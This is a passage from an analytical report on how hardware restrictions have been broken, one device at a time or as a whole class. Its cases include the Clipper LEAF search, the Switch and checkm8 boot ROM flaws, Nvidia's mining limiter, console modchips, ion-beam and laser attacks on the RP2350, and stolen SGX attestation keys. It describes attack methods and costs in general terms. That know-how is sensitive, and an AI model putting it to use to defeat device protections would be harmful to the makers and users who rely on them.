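Matt Blaze worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and had a prototype card from the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the cipher. The card, which plugged into a computer, would test any string it received. Blaze's program gave it random strings until one passed. A receiving chip would accept that string too, but an investigator who decrypted it would find meaningless numbers where the serial number and session key should have been. The card took about 38 milliseconds per test, so the average search took

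65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

The tests are independent, so the chance that a search is still running after t minutes is about e^(−t/41.5). Half of all searches would finish within 29 minutes, and one in twenty would take more than two hours.

The method worked without opening a chip or learning any key, and it applied to every chip that followed the protocol. But the search had to be repeated for each session key, because a string that passed for one would almost certainly fail for the next. Somebody who sent 20 encrypted messages a day would need nearly 14 hours of card time each day. The formula C(N) = F + N·u accounts for this repeated work only if u includes every future search.

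How much the delay mattered depended on the use. Blaze built a program for storing encrypted files that ran the search in the background, where users would barely notice it. A telephone caller could not wait 42 minutes for a connection, although 60 cards working in parallel would have cut the average to under 45 seconds. Two people who both modified their software could avoid the search entirely. The sender would transmit no field, and the receiver's card would generate and load its own. The search was the more serious threat because it let one user evade the wiretap while talking to somebody with an ordinary device.

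Blaze considered several repairs. Slowing each test to two seconds would have raised the average search to about 36 hours, but it would also have delayed every honest connection, and an attacker could have used more cards. A limit on wrong attempts would have let an enemy disable a device by sending it noise. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search on one card to about five years, but the field had no spare room, and enlarging it would have meant redesigning the chips, the protocol and the applications. Devices that communicate have to change together, which can make a protocol flaw as hard to correct as one in a boot ROM. Blaze did suggest fitting the longer checksum into the existing 128 bits by leaving 16 bits out of the encrypted session key, which investigators would then find by trial.

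The standards agency NIST (1994) responded that the system still met its basic design objective. An article from EFF, a digital-rights group, quoted an AT&T spokesman who said Clipper telephones were different because they worked in real time and gave users no access to the field. The point about access had some merit. In the retrospective *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalled that experimenting with AT&T's telephone would have meant removing the chip, working out its connections and building an interface to a computer. The card, by contrast, came with an open software interface. The same weakness could therefore allow a class break in one product and something closer to a per-device attack in another, depending on what the manufacturer built around the chip.

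In 1994 Blaze expected people to distribute attack programs for the card over the Internet, and thought that installing them would take little or no skill. Nobody found out whether he was right, because AT&T was the only company to build a full product on the system, and the government gave up the policy by the end of the decade. In 2011 Blaze thought that Clipper would have failed even with a stronger check, because it required special hardware while software encryption was becoming almost free.

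### The Nintendo Switch

The Switch, Nintendo's 2017 games console, uses an Nvidia processor called the Tegra X1. In April 2018, hackers published a flaw in that processor's boot ROM. The flaw was in a recovery mode that factories and repairers use to load software over USB. This mode was supposed to accept only signed software, but its USB code copied as much data as the connected computer requested, without checking that it would fit. The excess data overwrote memory that the boot ROM was using, and the processor could then run unsigned code.

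Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, thought that the flaw affected all Tegra chips released before the T186 model, whatever software they ran. The class was therefore much larger than one console. Nvidia also sold the chips for Android devices, so one mistake by Nvidia made several manufacturers' devices vulnerable. TechCrunch put the number of affected devices in the millions.

Several people had found the flaw independently. The group fail0verflow, which had earlier broken the PlayStation 3's security, had reported it to Google and planned to publish when a 90-day waiting period ended on 25 April. According to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, somebody else leaked it two days earlier. Temkin had planned to wait until June, but knew that another group was claiming it would sell a product based on the same or an equivalent flaw. Anyone who wants to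 keep such a flaw secret, whether for profit or to protect the maker, has to hope that no other owner finds it.

Nintendo could not fix the flaw in consoles it had already sold. The factory can store small corrections to a Tegra chip's boot ROM, called "ipatches", in fuses on the chip. But once the manufacturer burns another fuse to mark the chip as finished, it can no longer write to the others. In July 2018, Orland reported in *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new, more hack-resistant Switch hardware* that newly sold consoles had a factory correction that blocked the attack. This capped N, the number of devices the attack could unlock. Owners of corrected consoles later turned to modchips.

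The attack changed only working memory, so the owner had to connect the console to another device at each start. This took a few minutes and required no spare parts. The temporary change also helped owners, because fail0verflow's method did not touch the console's built-in storage and Nintendo's existing software could not detect it. An owner could run Linux through the USB cable one day and start the console normally the next.

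### checkm8 and the iPhone

On 27 September 2019, a researcher using the name axi0mX released checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM in seven generations of Apple chips, the A5 to the A11. It affected every iPhone from the 4S to the X, along with many iPads, several Apple Watches and other products. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) explained that the attack worked on any version of the operating system.

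Apple's A12 and A13 chips resisted the attack. In an interview that iMore quoted, axi0mX said that the attack combined several errors, some of them minor on their own, and that Apple had corrected some of them in the newer chips. An attack that needs several errors can therefore stop working when the maker fixes one of them. Apple was still selling an iPad and an iPod touch with the older A10 chip at the time, so customers could buy a new device with the flaw after Apple had released phones without it. Corrected Switch units could look identical to vulnerable ones, but the chip generation showed whether an Apple device was vulnerable.

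Like the Switch attack, checkm8 required physical possession of the device and a USB connection, and restarting the phone undid its effects. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, who wrote the advisory for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, knew of no practical remedy except switching to a device with a different chip. A security specialist quoted in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019) pointed out that checkm8 was not itself a jailbreak, a tool that removes Apple's restrictions so that the owner can install software of any origin. An ordinary owner would have found checkm8 extremely difficult to use. Other developers then built a jailbreak called checkra1n on top of it, which took further work that their users did not have to repeat.

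### What the iPhone's second processor still protected

Apple's chips since the A7 contain the Secure Enclave, a small separate processor that manages the keys to the owner's data. It has its own boot ROM and checks its own firmware, so an attacker who takes over the main processor does not automatically control the Enclave.

Decrypting the data also requires the phone's device key, which no software can read, according to Apple's *Glossary*. The phone combines this key with the owner's passcode to make the encryption keys. An attacker therefore has to guess the passcode on that phone, which limits the rate of guessing and prevents dividing the work among many computers. With checkm8, an attacker could run code on any affected phone, but reading the data on a locked one still took separate work.

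On earlier phones, which lacked this division, Trail of Bits used a previous boot ROM flaw in 2013 to find passcodes by trying them one after another, according to the firm's *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019). Apple later added counters and enforced delays to the Enclave to counter such guessing.

Apple also used the Enclave to make checkm8 less useful, although it could not remove the flaw. With iOS 14, it updated the Enclave's firmware on the A10 and later chips. After the update, a phone that had started through the recovery mode checkm8 used would crash when the Enclave received a request to decrypt the owner's data. The developers of checkra1n could not easily get around this, because checkm8 gave them no control of the Enclave. On the A10, they took control of it with a separate vulnerability called "blackbird". On the A11, according to iDownloadBlog, owners could jailbreak iOS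 14 only if they gave up the passcode and fingerprint or face recognition. A maker can therefore make an unpatchable flaw less useful by changing updatable code elsewhere in the device, but only for owners who want the update.

In July 2020 the Chinese research group Team Pangu reported a flaw in the Secure Enclave itself that it considered unpatchable, according to AppleInsider's *Security Enclave vulnerability seems scary, but won't affect most iPhone users*. Newer boot ROMs have also had flaws. In 2019 iMore advised owners worried about checkm8 to move to an iPhone XR, XS or 11, whose A12 and A13 chips resisted it. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8*, published on 18 June 2026, described an attack on the boot ROM of those chips. The attack relied on a hardware error in the USB controller and a mistake in how the firmware configured it. Paradigm Shift told Apple before publishing,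 but this could not help phones already in use, and the firm advised owners to move to newer hardware.

Apple had partly prepared for the possibility that the main boot ROM might fail. Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* explains that on A12 chips, if the main processor has entered its recovery mode, the Enclave's own boot ROM locks a setting so that nobody can reach data protected by the passcode. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* reported that usbliter8 does not affect the Enclave directly, but that control of the main processor gives attackers more ways to try to attack it.

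### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent on graphics chips for a restriction on AI chips is Lite Hash Rate (LHR), which Nvidia used to make gaming cards less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. Ethereum miners earned money by running a calculation called Ethash as many times per second as they could. Graphics cards were good at it, and miners bought so many that prices rose and gamers were left short of cards.

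Nvidia introduced the limiter on the RTX 3060 in February 2021. The card had to run games at full speed, so the limiter looked specifically for the Ethash calculation and cut its speed roughly in half when it detected it. Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, described the limiter as one half of a plan to steer large miners towards a separate line of Nvidia mining cards. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to other gaming cards.

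| Date | Restricted cards | Mining speed available |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 at launch | about 50% |
| March 2021 | RTX 3060 with Nvidia's own test driver | 100%, in some configurations |
| August 2021 | LHR cards with the mining program NBMiner | about 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | versions 1 and 2 of the limiter, with NiceHash's program | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | version 3, with NiceHash's program | 90% |

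Nvidia itself caused the first break. In March 2021 it published a test version of its driver, the software through which a computer controls a graphics card, containing internal development code that lifted the limit. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded it could keep it. The mistake showed that enforcement depended at least partly on software that Nvidia sent to its customers.

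Miners then used the program NBMiner to recover about 70% of full speed by August. Another program, T-Rex, let a card mine Ethereum at a reduced rate while using the idle 30% to mine a different currency. The second approach did not need to defeat the limiter, because a restriction on one calculation leaves the chip free to do others.

NiceHash, a mining-software company, announced the full unlock on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti for *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, and the card's hash rate rose from 77 million hashes per second under the limiter to a steady 108 to 110 million.

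A download was enough because the limiter was enforced and bypassed entirely in software on the owner's computer. Every card with a given version of the limiter behaved the same way, so NiceHash could find a bypass once and build it into the mining program its customers already used. Customers did not have to open the card or connect it to a second machine. If the card restarted, they started the mining program again, as they would have done anyway. NiceHash's business depended on people mining with its software, which gave it a reason to do the initial work and distribute the result.

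The remaining drawbacks were minor. The program at first ran only on Windows, and miners had to be careful what they installed because an earlier "unlocker" was malware. The gain was modest per card but easy to multiply. Tom's Hardware estimated that a 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day. If that figure applies to an unlocked card and earnings rise in proportion to speed, the unlock was worth about $1 a day per card, or $1,000 a day to someone with a thousand cards.

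NiceHash's first release had no effect on two models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had version 3 of the limiter. Tom's Hardware found its 3080 still limited to about 65 million hashes per second. Twelve days after the full unlock, NiceHash released an update that recovered 90% on these cards too, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Version 3 required more development work, but probably much less than the original attack, because NiceHash's engineers already knew how the earlier versions behaved.

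Nvidia could have responded with a new driver, but Tom's Hardware doubted that this was worth the effort because owners of cards already sold could keep their old drivers. Miners have less reason than gamers to update, since a card used only for mining can run for years on an old driver. So although the limiter was in updatable code, the flaw was nearly as permanent for miners as one in a boot ROM.

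The full unlock came about fifteen months after the limiter's launch, and a restriction on a product with a short commercial life may not need to last much longer. Harmer found it hard to judge the limiter's effect on card prices, which had already risen far above Nvidia's recommended level before most of the restricted cards came out. By May 2022, cryptocurrency prices were falling and higher electricity prices had made mining unprofitable in many regions. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

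## Which attacks must be repeated on each device, and how cheap do they get?

Miners could unlock an Nvidia card with a download, but attackers have broken many other restrictions only by working on one device at a time with a soldering iron, a laser or an ion beam. The cost per device ranges from tens of dollars for a games console to more than half a million dollars for reading a single key out of a chip by older methods. Costs have fallen at both ends of that range.

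### Modchips for disc consoles

Sony's first PlayStation (1994) moved games from cartridges to CDs just as CD recorders were becoming affordable. According to Prado's *Breaking the console*, Sony responded by having the drive's firmware check each disc for a region-specific mark. Home recorders could not reproduce the mark. A modchip supplied the signal a genuine disc would have produced, so the console accepted a copy.

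The program inside the modchip was the same for every PlayStation, and anyone who had one chip could copy it. But someone still had to open each console and solder wires to the right points. PlayStation 2 modchips also had to get copied discs past a check, but they usually needed many more connections, so they took longer to install and were easier to install incorrectly. Console modchips have typically sold for around $50.

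Huang's method did not work on the Xbox 360, which kept its boot ROM inside the processor and had different keys in each unit. In 2011 hackers published a way around these protections, the reset glitch. When the console starts, it compares a fingerprint of its software with the expected value and stops if they differ. The hackers slowed the processor and sent a pulse along its reset line that was too short to restart it but could make it continue as if the values matched. Owners needed to install a small board in the console to time the pulse, and the board had to repeat the glitch at every start.

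The glitch worked on about one attempt in four. After a failure the board tried again, so a modified console could take anywhere from a few seconds to a few minutes to start. Only the soldering adds to q, the chance of ruining a device, because a missed glitch just delays the start while a soldering mistake can destroy the console. An attack that fails most of the time can therefore still have a low unit cost, as long as its failures do no damage.

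### The Switch before and after the 2018 fix

Early and late units of the Nintendo Switch run the same software but need different attacks, so the two kinds of attack can be compared on one product. The early consoles have the boot ROM flaw that Nintendo could not fix after sale. Their owners need only a tiny dongle, or in the worst case a paper clip, according to *How to hack your Nintendo Switch, 2023 Edition* (2023), a guide on the hobbyist site Wololo. The corrected consoles sold from the summer of 2018 and the later V2, Lite and OLED models need a modchip.

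The modchips glitch the processor so that it fails a check and runs unsigned code, as *Picofly* (2023), another article on Wololo, explains. Their price changed quickly:

| Date | What the owner bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | ready-made modchip | close to $150 |
| March 2023 | HWFLY, a ready-made clone | $60 to $100 |
| March 2023 | Picofly, in parts | under $10 |
| April 2023 | cheapest ready-made modchip on AliExpress | $35 |

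The price at the start of the table was high partly because of law enforcement. The first modchips for the later consoles came from Team Xecuter, a group that had sold console-hacking products for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group "Team Xecuter" in Custody* describes an indictment that listed more than a dozen members, including developers, manufacturers, website designers and resellers around the world. Police arrested two of its leaders in September 2020. Production stopped, and the remaining chips became scarce and expensive until Chinese electronics retailers began selling clones in 2022.

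Team Xecuter made money from both kinds of attack. Its SX Pro kit for early consoles included a small tool for triggering the recovery mode, according to a fact sheet from the IPR Center (2022), a US government body that coordinates action against piracy. For later consoles it sold the SX Core and SX Lite, which owners had to solder in. It also sold a licence to unlock the full features of its firmware, so it could charge for every early console even though unlocking one more cost it almost nothing. The IPR Center put the group's revenue from modchips at tens of millions of dollars, and investigators expected the losses from its Switch products alone to exceed $50 million.

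The Picofly then cut most of the cost of the board by replacing the programmable chip in earlier designs with the RP2040, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) that costs about $3. Hobbyists began discussing it on a forum in December 2022, and an encrypted version of its firmware leaked in January. In March a forum member known as Rehius released a separate version, which another member partly decrypted. Within about three months, hobbyists could make their own alternative to a commercial product for around 15% of its price.

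Cheap boards did not make the soldering easier. Both Wololo articles warn that fitting the chip takes good soldering skills, and some owners paid someone else to do it. An undated ad on the Canadian classifieds site Kijiji offered installation for $200, or $300 for the OLED model, probably in Canadian dollars. The price included the chip, setup, some games and a one-year warranty. Chips were available for $35 to $100, so most of that money must have paid for labour, risk and profit. Customers did not need a local installer. Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wins $2 Million settlement against Switch modchip seller* describes a lawsuit in which Nintendo claimed that a seller modified consoles customers sent in by post. The seller agreed to a $2 million settlement.

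The formula for unit cost shows why owners might pay an experienced installer. Suppose a beginner buys $10 of parts and has a one-in-five chance of ruining a $300 console. The unit cost is ($10 + $60)/0.8, or about $88. Suppose an experienced installer spends $60 on a ready-made chip and labour and ruins one console in fifty. The unit cost is then ($60 + $6)/0.98, or about $67. These failure rates are invented, but they show how the installer can be cheaper even when the chip and labour cost several times as much as the beginner's parts. A warranty moves the remaining risk from the customer to the installer.

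In 2023 the Wololo guide still recommended an early console as the easiest route. Owners of later models could sell theirs and buy an early one, so the price difference between the two limited what it made sense to pay for a modchip. Nintendo's fix raised the cost per console from almost nothing to between $35 and $200, and made owners depend on people who could solder. This discouraged casual owners, but a business still grew up around the later models.

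### The Xbox One after twelve years

Microsoft's next console, the Xbox One, lasted much longer. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), who worked on the console's security, said that hackers had modified every earlier console to allow piracy. The Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had by then survived for almost six years. Microsoft had assumed that the owner would attack the hardware, so it designed the processor not to trust data from storage or even from main memory.

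In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented "Bliss", an attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM, at the RE//verse conference. It uses voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs the processor's power supply. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) reported that the attack works only on the original 2013 model and requires several hardware modifications.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes an attack that glitches the security processor twice during a single startup. The first glitch makes the processor skip the code that turns on memory protection. The second comes while the processor is copying data the attacker controls, and makes the processor run that data as code. This happens before the console checks any signature, so the attacker controls everything that follows.

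Microsoft made the glitches hard to time. The boot ROM has delays of random length, and the console gives no usable status messages during start-up, so Gaasedelen had to infer the processor's progress from its power use and its communication with other parts. Finding settings that worked took millions of attempts. Even with good settings, each of the two glitches succeeds about once in a hundred tries, so both succeed together about once in 10,000.

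At that rate the console would need an average of 10,000 attempts for each successful start. If each attempt took one second (an invented figure), the owner would wait nearly three hours on average, and one start in twenty would take more than eight hours. But the two success rates multiply, so if better timing raised each from 1% to 10%, the average would fall to 100 attempts, or under two minutes.

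Nobody has to find the two vulnerable moments again or rebuild Gaasedelen's measuring instruments. Somebody must still open each additional console and connect the glitching hardware, and the attack must succeed again whenever the console restarts. The tuning also has to be done only once if the same settings work on every 2013 console. If small differences between chips upset the timing, each console might need its own long search, although a machine could run it unattended.

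TechSpot reported speculation that developers would turn Bliss into something like a modchip. Hacker News commenter mike_hearn thought this possible, but warned that starting the console might take a while and that Microsoft could still look for modified consoles online. Newer consoles have also largely replaced the Xbox One, so a modchip maker would have fewer customers than Team Xecuter had.

Glitching one console can help people who never modify their own. The attack lets Gaasedelen decrypt all of the console's firmware, and other researchers can search the decrypted code for programming errors. If they found one that software could exploit, owners would no longer need the glitch. A per-device attack can therefore do some of the one-time work needed for a class break.

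### Opening the chip

Unlike modchips and voltage glitches, which leave the processor intact, invasive attacks go inside it, where the keys are. *Tamper Resistance* describes how these attacks became harder on smartcards. In the early 1990s, about a millilitre of strong acid was enough to expose a chip for probing. In 1995, manufacturers began covering chips with a mesh of fine sensor lines. If the chip detected a break in the mesh when it powered up, it erased its keys.

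A focused ion beam can both cut and deposit material, so an operator can make a path through such a mesh and build a tiny metal contact on the wire underneath. Some manufacturers added hard coatings that force the operator to work slowly, because electrical charge can build up and damage the chip. In the 2020 edition of his textbook, Anderson thought that laboratories could rent the equipment and buy the software, and that skilled reverse engineers had become the scarce resource.

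Published costs for ion-beam work vary widely. Anderson puts machine rental at about $100 an hour, and *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) found university machines for as little as $50 an hour, though using one takes a lot of training. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) puts ion-beam attacks at $100,000 or more. The hourly rates cover only machine time, while a complete attack also needs specialists, other equipment and chips to practise on. The attack can also fail, because removing a chip's packaging and protective layers may destroy the chip.

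In the 2008 edition of his textbook, Anderson estimated that defeating a well-protected smartcard took about a year and more than $1 million. By 2019 he expected such costs to fall. Estimates like these mostly describe the first successful attack. There is better evidence about later attacks for the RP2350, a much cheaper chip with less protection, because several teams attacked it and published their methods.

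### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, released the RP2350 in August 2024 as the successor to the RP2040, the chip in the Picofly. The RP2350 can be locked to run only signed code, and it has circuits that try to detect glitches. To find its weaknesses early, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody succeeded, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, and paid the full prize for each, a total of $80,000. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

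All five required physical possession of the chip. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, listed what each attacker needed:

| Attack | Equipment | Modification of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt power to the memory holding the settings | voltage glitching equipment | yes |
| Make the USB start-up code skip an instruction | voltage glitching equipment | none |
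| Disturb the signature check | laser | yes |
| Disturb the code that locks the secret | electromagnetic pulse equipment | none |
| Read the stored bits directly | ion beam | yes |

The modifications are irreversible and can destroy the chip. Attacks without them are easier to repeat, but finding one can still be slow. Marius Muench, who found the USB attack, described several months of work and many dead ends. The chip's glitch detectors did little to stop the attack because they were calibrated for the chip's normal clock speed, and the USB code runs on a slower clock. Hextree got around the same detectors with electromagnetic pulses, which affect only a small part of the chip and may not trigger them.

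Kévin Courdesses used a laser for the same reason. The laser shone on the back of the chip through a hole ground in the package, and a single well-timed pulse made the chip check the signature of a different program from the one it was about to run. Courdesses built the laser system at home, and according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), such systems have brought the cost of this kind of attack below €1,000. Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had lowered its estimate of the cost and complexity of laser attacks.

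Muench and colleagues reported that later revisions of the chip, A3 and A4, fixed four of the five attacks, but they listed no fix for the ion-beam attack.

### Reading a key with an ion beam

The security company IOActive developed the ion-beam attack. The RP2350 stores its keys in antifuses, tiny components that insulate until the factory or a customer programs them to conduct. The change is far too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope, and suppliers had claimed that physical attacks could not recover the data.

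Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of older methods in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*. A laboratory can cut out a sliver of the chip and examine it under a more powerful microscope for slightly over $3,000 per specimen, but a specimen may contain only one bit. Reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars, even if the attacker already knew where the key was.

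IOActive instead scanned the whole area with an ion beam. The beam leaves a small electric charge on the surface, which drains away only where there is a conducting path. The difference appears as light and dark spots in the image. The image shows many bits at once, so the effort needed to read a key no longer depends much on its length.

After practising on blank chips, the team needed only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours of machine time. At Anderson's rental price, five hours would cost $500. If the day's labour cost $800 (an invented figure), the total would be $1,300, about 1/400 of the older method's cost.

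The attack reads adjacent memory cells in pairs and shows only whether at least one of the two holds a 1. Raspberry Pi suggested storing each bit as a pair that always contains a single 1, so the attack gives the same result whatever the bit is. Zonenberg and colleagues thought that further work might make it possible to read the two cells separately. They had tested only one memory design, in a chip made with 40-nanometre technology, which is far coarser than that of recent processors.

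As with smartcards, a $1,300 reading is a per-device attack only if each unit has its own key. One target Zonenberg and colleagues had in mind was the key that decrypts a product's firmware. A company that sends the same encrypted update to all its customers needs the same key in every unit.

### A laser attack on the corrected chip

The A4 revision of the RP2350 included stronger protection against glitches. In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) reported a laser attack that recovered a test secret from this revision. Antoine Plin did the work as an intern at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, using equipment worth about $250,000.

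The attack targeted the RP2350's debug port, which engineers use to inspect a running processor. Manufacturers can permanently disable the port before they sell a product, and the chip records this setting in eight places so that a single error cannot undo it. But while the chip is running, one register (a few bits of working memory) can override the setting. An attacker who could change that register could re-enable the port despite the eight copies.

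Plin first had to find the register on the chip. Circuits emit a very faint light when they switch, so Plin photographed the chip while a program repeatedly switched the register's bits, then compared the images. The five comparisons took about 11 hours each and narrowed the search so much that the successful laser scan covered only about 0.006% of the chip's logic area. In that area Plin found two spots, 1.7 thousandths of a millimetre apart, where laser pulses reopened the debug port.

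Once the laser was calibrated, reopening the port took as little as five seconds. The effect lasted until the chip fully reset, after which the attacker would need the laser again. Plin concluded that new firmware could not fully prevent the attack, because the chip has a rescue mode in which the firmware does not run.

Plin tested one chip. Every A4 has the same layout, so the two spots should be in the same place on the next one, and an attacker who read the paper could skip most of the 55 hours of photography. The attacker would still need to expose the back of the next chip through destructive preparation and align the laser with a target far smaller than the width of a hair. A cheaper laser might be good enough now that the spots are known. Courdesses's home-built system cost a tiny fraction of Plin's, but it attacked a different weakness, and nobody has shown that it could hit these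 spots.

### The first device and the hundredth

The published attacks have much larger fixed costs than unit costs, though all of them leave some work on every device:

| Attack | Paid once | Paid for each device |
|---|---|---|
| Switch modchip | finding the glitch, designing the board | a chip for $35 or more and soldering, or about $200 fitted |
| Xbox One glitch | studying the boot ROM, finding two glitches, millions of tuning attempts | opening and wiring the console, then thousands of attempts at each start |
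| Ion-beam reading of the RP2350 | practice on blank chips | a day of preparation and a few hours of machine time |
| Laser attack on the RP2350 A4 | a $250,000 laboratory, about 55 hours of imaging, laser scans | opening the package, aligning the laser, a few seconds of pulses after each full reset |

Plin's laboratory costs $2,500 a chip when spread over 100 chips and $25 a chip when spread over 10,000. At the higher volume, preparation and alignment account for most of the cost per chip, and both should get cheaper with practice. Technicians will ruin fewer packages as they open more identical ones, and a laboratory may be able to prepare several chips at once.

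The supply of machines eventually limits how many chips an attacker can process. Suppose an ion-beam job takes five hours. One machine running day and night could finish about 1,750 chips a year. To process 10,000 chips in 90 days, an attacker would need at least 24 machines and enough trained operators for every shift. At $100 an hour, renting the machines would cost $5 million. A large organisation could afford this, but it would have trouble finding the machines and operators quickly, and even more trouble doing so quietly.

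### Skilled work at factory scale

Soldering has no such limit, as the trade in rebuilt graphics cards shows. Since about 2023, workshops in China have been converting Nvidia gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 for use in AI servers. Workers remove the main processor from its board, solder it to a new one with room for twice the memory, and add a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit side by side. This doesn't defeat a lock, but it is delicate work on expensive chips, and workers must repeat all of it for each card.

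As a rough estimate, if a technician costs a workshop $100 a day and finishes four cards a day, labour is $25 a card, and 100 technicians would finish 10,000 cards in 25 working days. If each card is valued at its launch price of about $1,600, ruining one in fifty costs $32 per card attempted. That is more than the labour, so a workshop handling expensive cards would do better to hire careful technicians than low-paid ones.

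Attacks that need only board work, like the Switch modchips, could use the same workforce. A worker needs a steady hand, a microscope and good instructions, but does not have to understand the weakness. Attacks inside the silicon are harder to hand over to these workers because the features are thousands of times smaller than a solder joint, and a machine has to do most of the work. If a restriction depends on a chip that a technician can unsolder and replace, the cost of defeating it on each device will be closer to that of a modchip than to that of an ion-beam job, however well the chip protects its keys.

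## Can breaking one device defeat a check on all the others?

Reading a key out of one chip with an ion beam leaves other chips unchanged. The key may still matter elsewhere, because it may protect something that anybody can copy, or let an ordinary computer pass itself off as a trusted device. In either case, a single per-device attack has the reach of a class break.

### A song in a vault

The 2002 dispute over Palladium was about this question. Palladium would have kept each PC's secrets in a hardware-protected "vault". Peter Biddle of Microsoft told the Cryptography mailing list that it should "fail well", so that a stolen secret would not lead to a "break once, run everywhere" attack. Nomen Nescio asked how that could be true of films and music, since anyone who opened one vault could take out the contents and play them on any machine.

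Biddle conceded that a hardware attack could extract everything from a PC, but argued that each machine had its own key protecting its own secrets: "Your hack on your machine won't let you learn the secrets on my machine." Wagner agreed, but replied that if a record company stores the latest Britney Spears song in every customer's vault, a pirate needs to open only one to get the song, even if the other machines' keys are still safe.

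Suppose a million PCs each have a vault that costs $1,000 to open (an invented figure). If each vault holds its owner's passwords, reading them all costs $1 billion. If every vault holds the same song, getting the song costs $1,000, even though the hardware and keys are the same in both cases. Biddle was describing how far an attack on the vault spreads, while Wagner was describing how far the contents spread. Wagner had the stronger argument about copy protection, because a record company cares only about the contents.

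The film player PowerDVD is a later example. It used SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a protected area in Intel processors, to guard the keys for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, PowerDVD also ran on PCs without the latest security updates, because requiring every customer to install them was impractical. The researchers broke SGX on one outdated PC and used what they found to extract the disc keys, which would have let anyone play the discs even if every other PC had been updated.

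Wagner ended by asking which applications would gain protection from Palladium that they could not get otherwise. Biddle's argument works well for a secret useful only to its owner, such as the key to a personal disk. Attestation is a harder case because the secret is the device's identity, and its value depends on who else trusts it.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the computer's other software, including the operating system. Attestation lets a remote party, the verifier, check that a program is running in a TEE. The details differ between manufacturers, but a typical exchange goes as follows.

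1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The processor calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the program's initial code and data.
3. It puts the hash, its firmware version and the random number into a report.
4. It signs the report with its attestation key, which it normally derives from a secret in the hardware.
5. The verifier checks the signature, and checks a certificate in which the chip's maker vouches for the key.
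6. The verifier compares the hash and the firmware version with the ones it expects. If they match, it sends the program confidential data or grants whatever permission is at stake.

The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that a genuine attestation report proves which code the processor loaded, but not that the code is correct.

Only the fourth step requires a secret. Somebody who has extracted the attestation key can write any hash and any firmware version into a report and sign it on an ordinary computer. The maker's certificate is still valid, because it certifies the key but doesn't show where the key is now. The verifier then sends confidential data to an unprotected machine, or accepts a false report that a program is following rules its owner has removed.

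The damage from one stolen key depends on whether the verifier can tell which chip signed. If a thousand computers use the key, a verifier that can identify the chip sees one chip signing suspiciously often, while a verifier that can't sees what look like a thousand different chips.

### Foreshadow

Intel's first version of SGX attestation deliberately hid which machine had produced a signature, to protect users' privacy. Two research teams showed the security consequences in 2018, after independently finding the same processor flaw and reporting it to Intel twenty days apart that January. To save time, the processors began working with data before they had finished checking whether the program was allowed to see it, which left traces that an attacker could use to infer the data.

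Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, used the flaw to read everything in SGX's protected areas, including the one that contained Intel's program for signing attestation reports. They extracted a machine's attestation key and used it to convince a remote verifier that a program was running inside SGX, when it was running outside under their full control.

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) later explained in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* why one key was enough. A verifier could not tell which key had signed a report, so any number of fake machines could share one stolen key until Intel revoked it. According to the original paper's abstract, the extracted keys "affect millions of devices". The researchers had not touched those devices or learned their secrets, so Biddle's argument about secrets still held for them. But the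 owners could no longer use a report to prove anything, because a genuine report looked the same as a forged one.

Foreshadow was also a class break in the ordinary sense, since software could exploit the flaw on most Intel processors with SGX, and Intel issued updates against it. But the damage from the stolen key did not depend on how the researchers got it. A laboratory that spent a month extracting one key with an ion beam could have used that key in the same way, and updates to other people's computers would not have stopped the laboratory.

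Revocation is the main remedy. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* noted that Intel could revoke compromised processors through its attestation system without users having to do anything. But Intel first has to learn that a key has been stolen, which is hard if the thief uses it sparingly, in reports that nobody can link to one another.

### Reading keys from the memory bus

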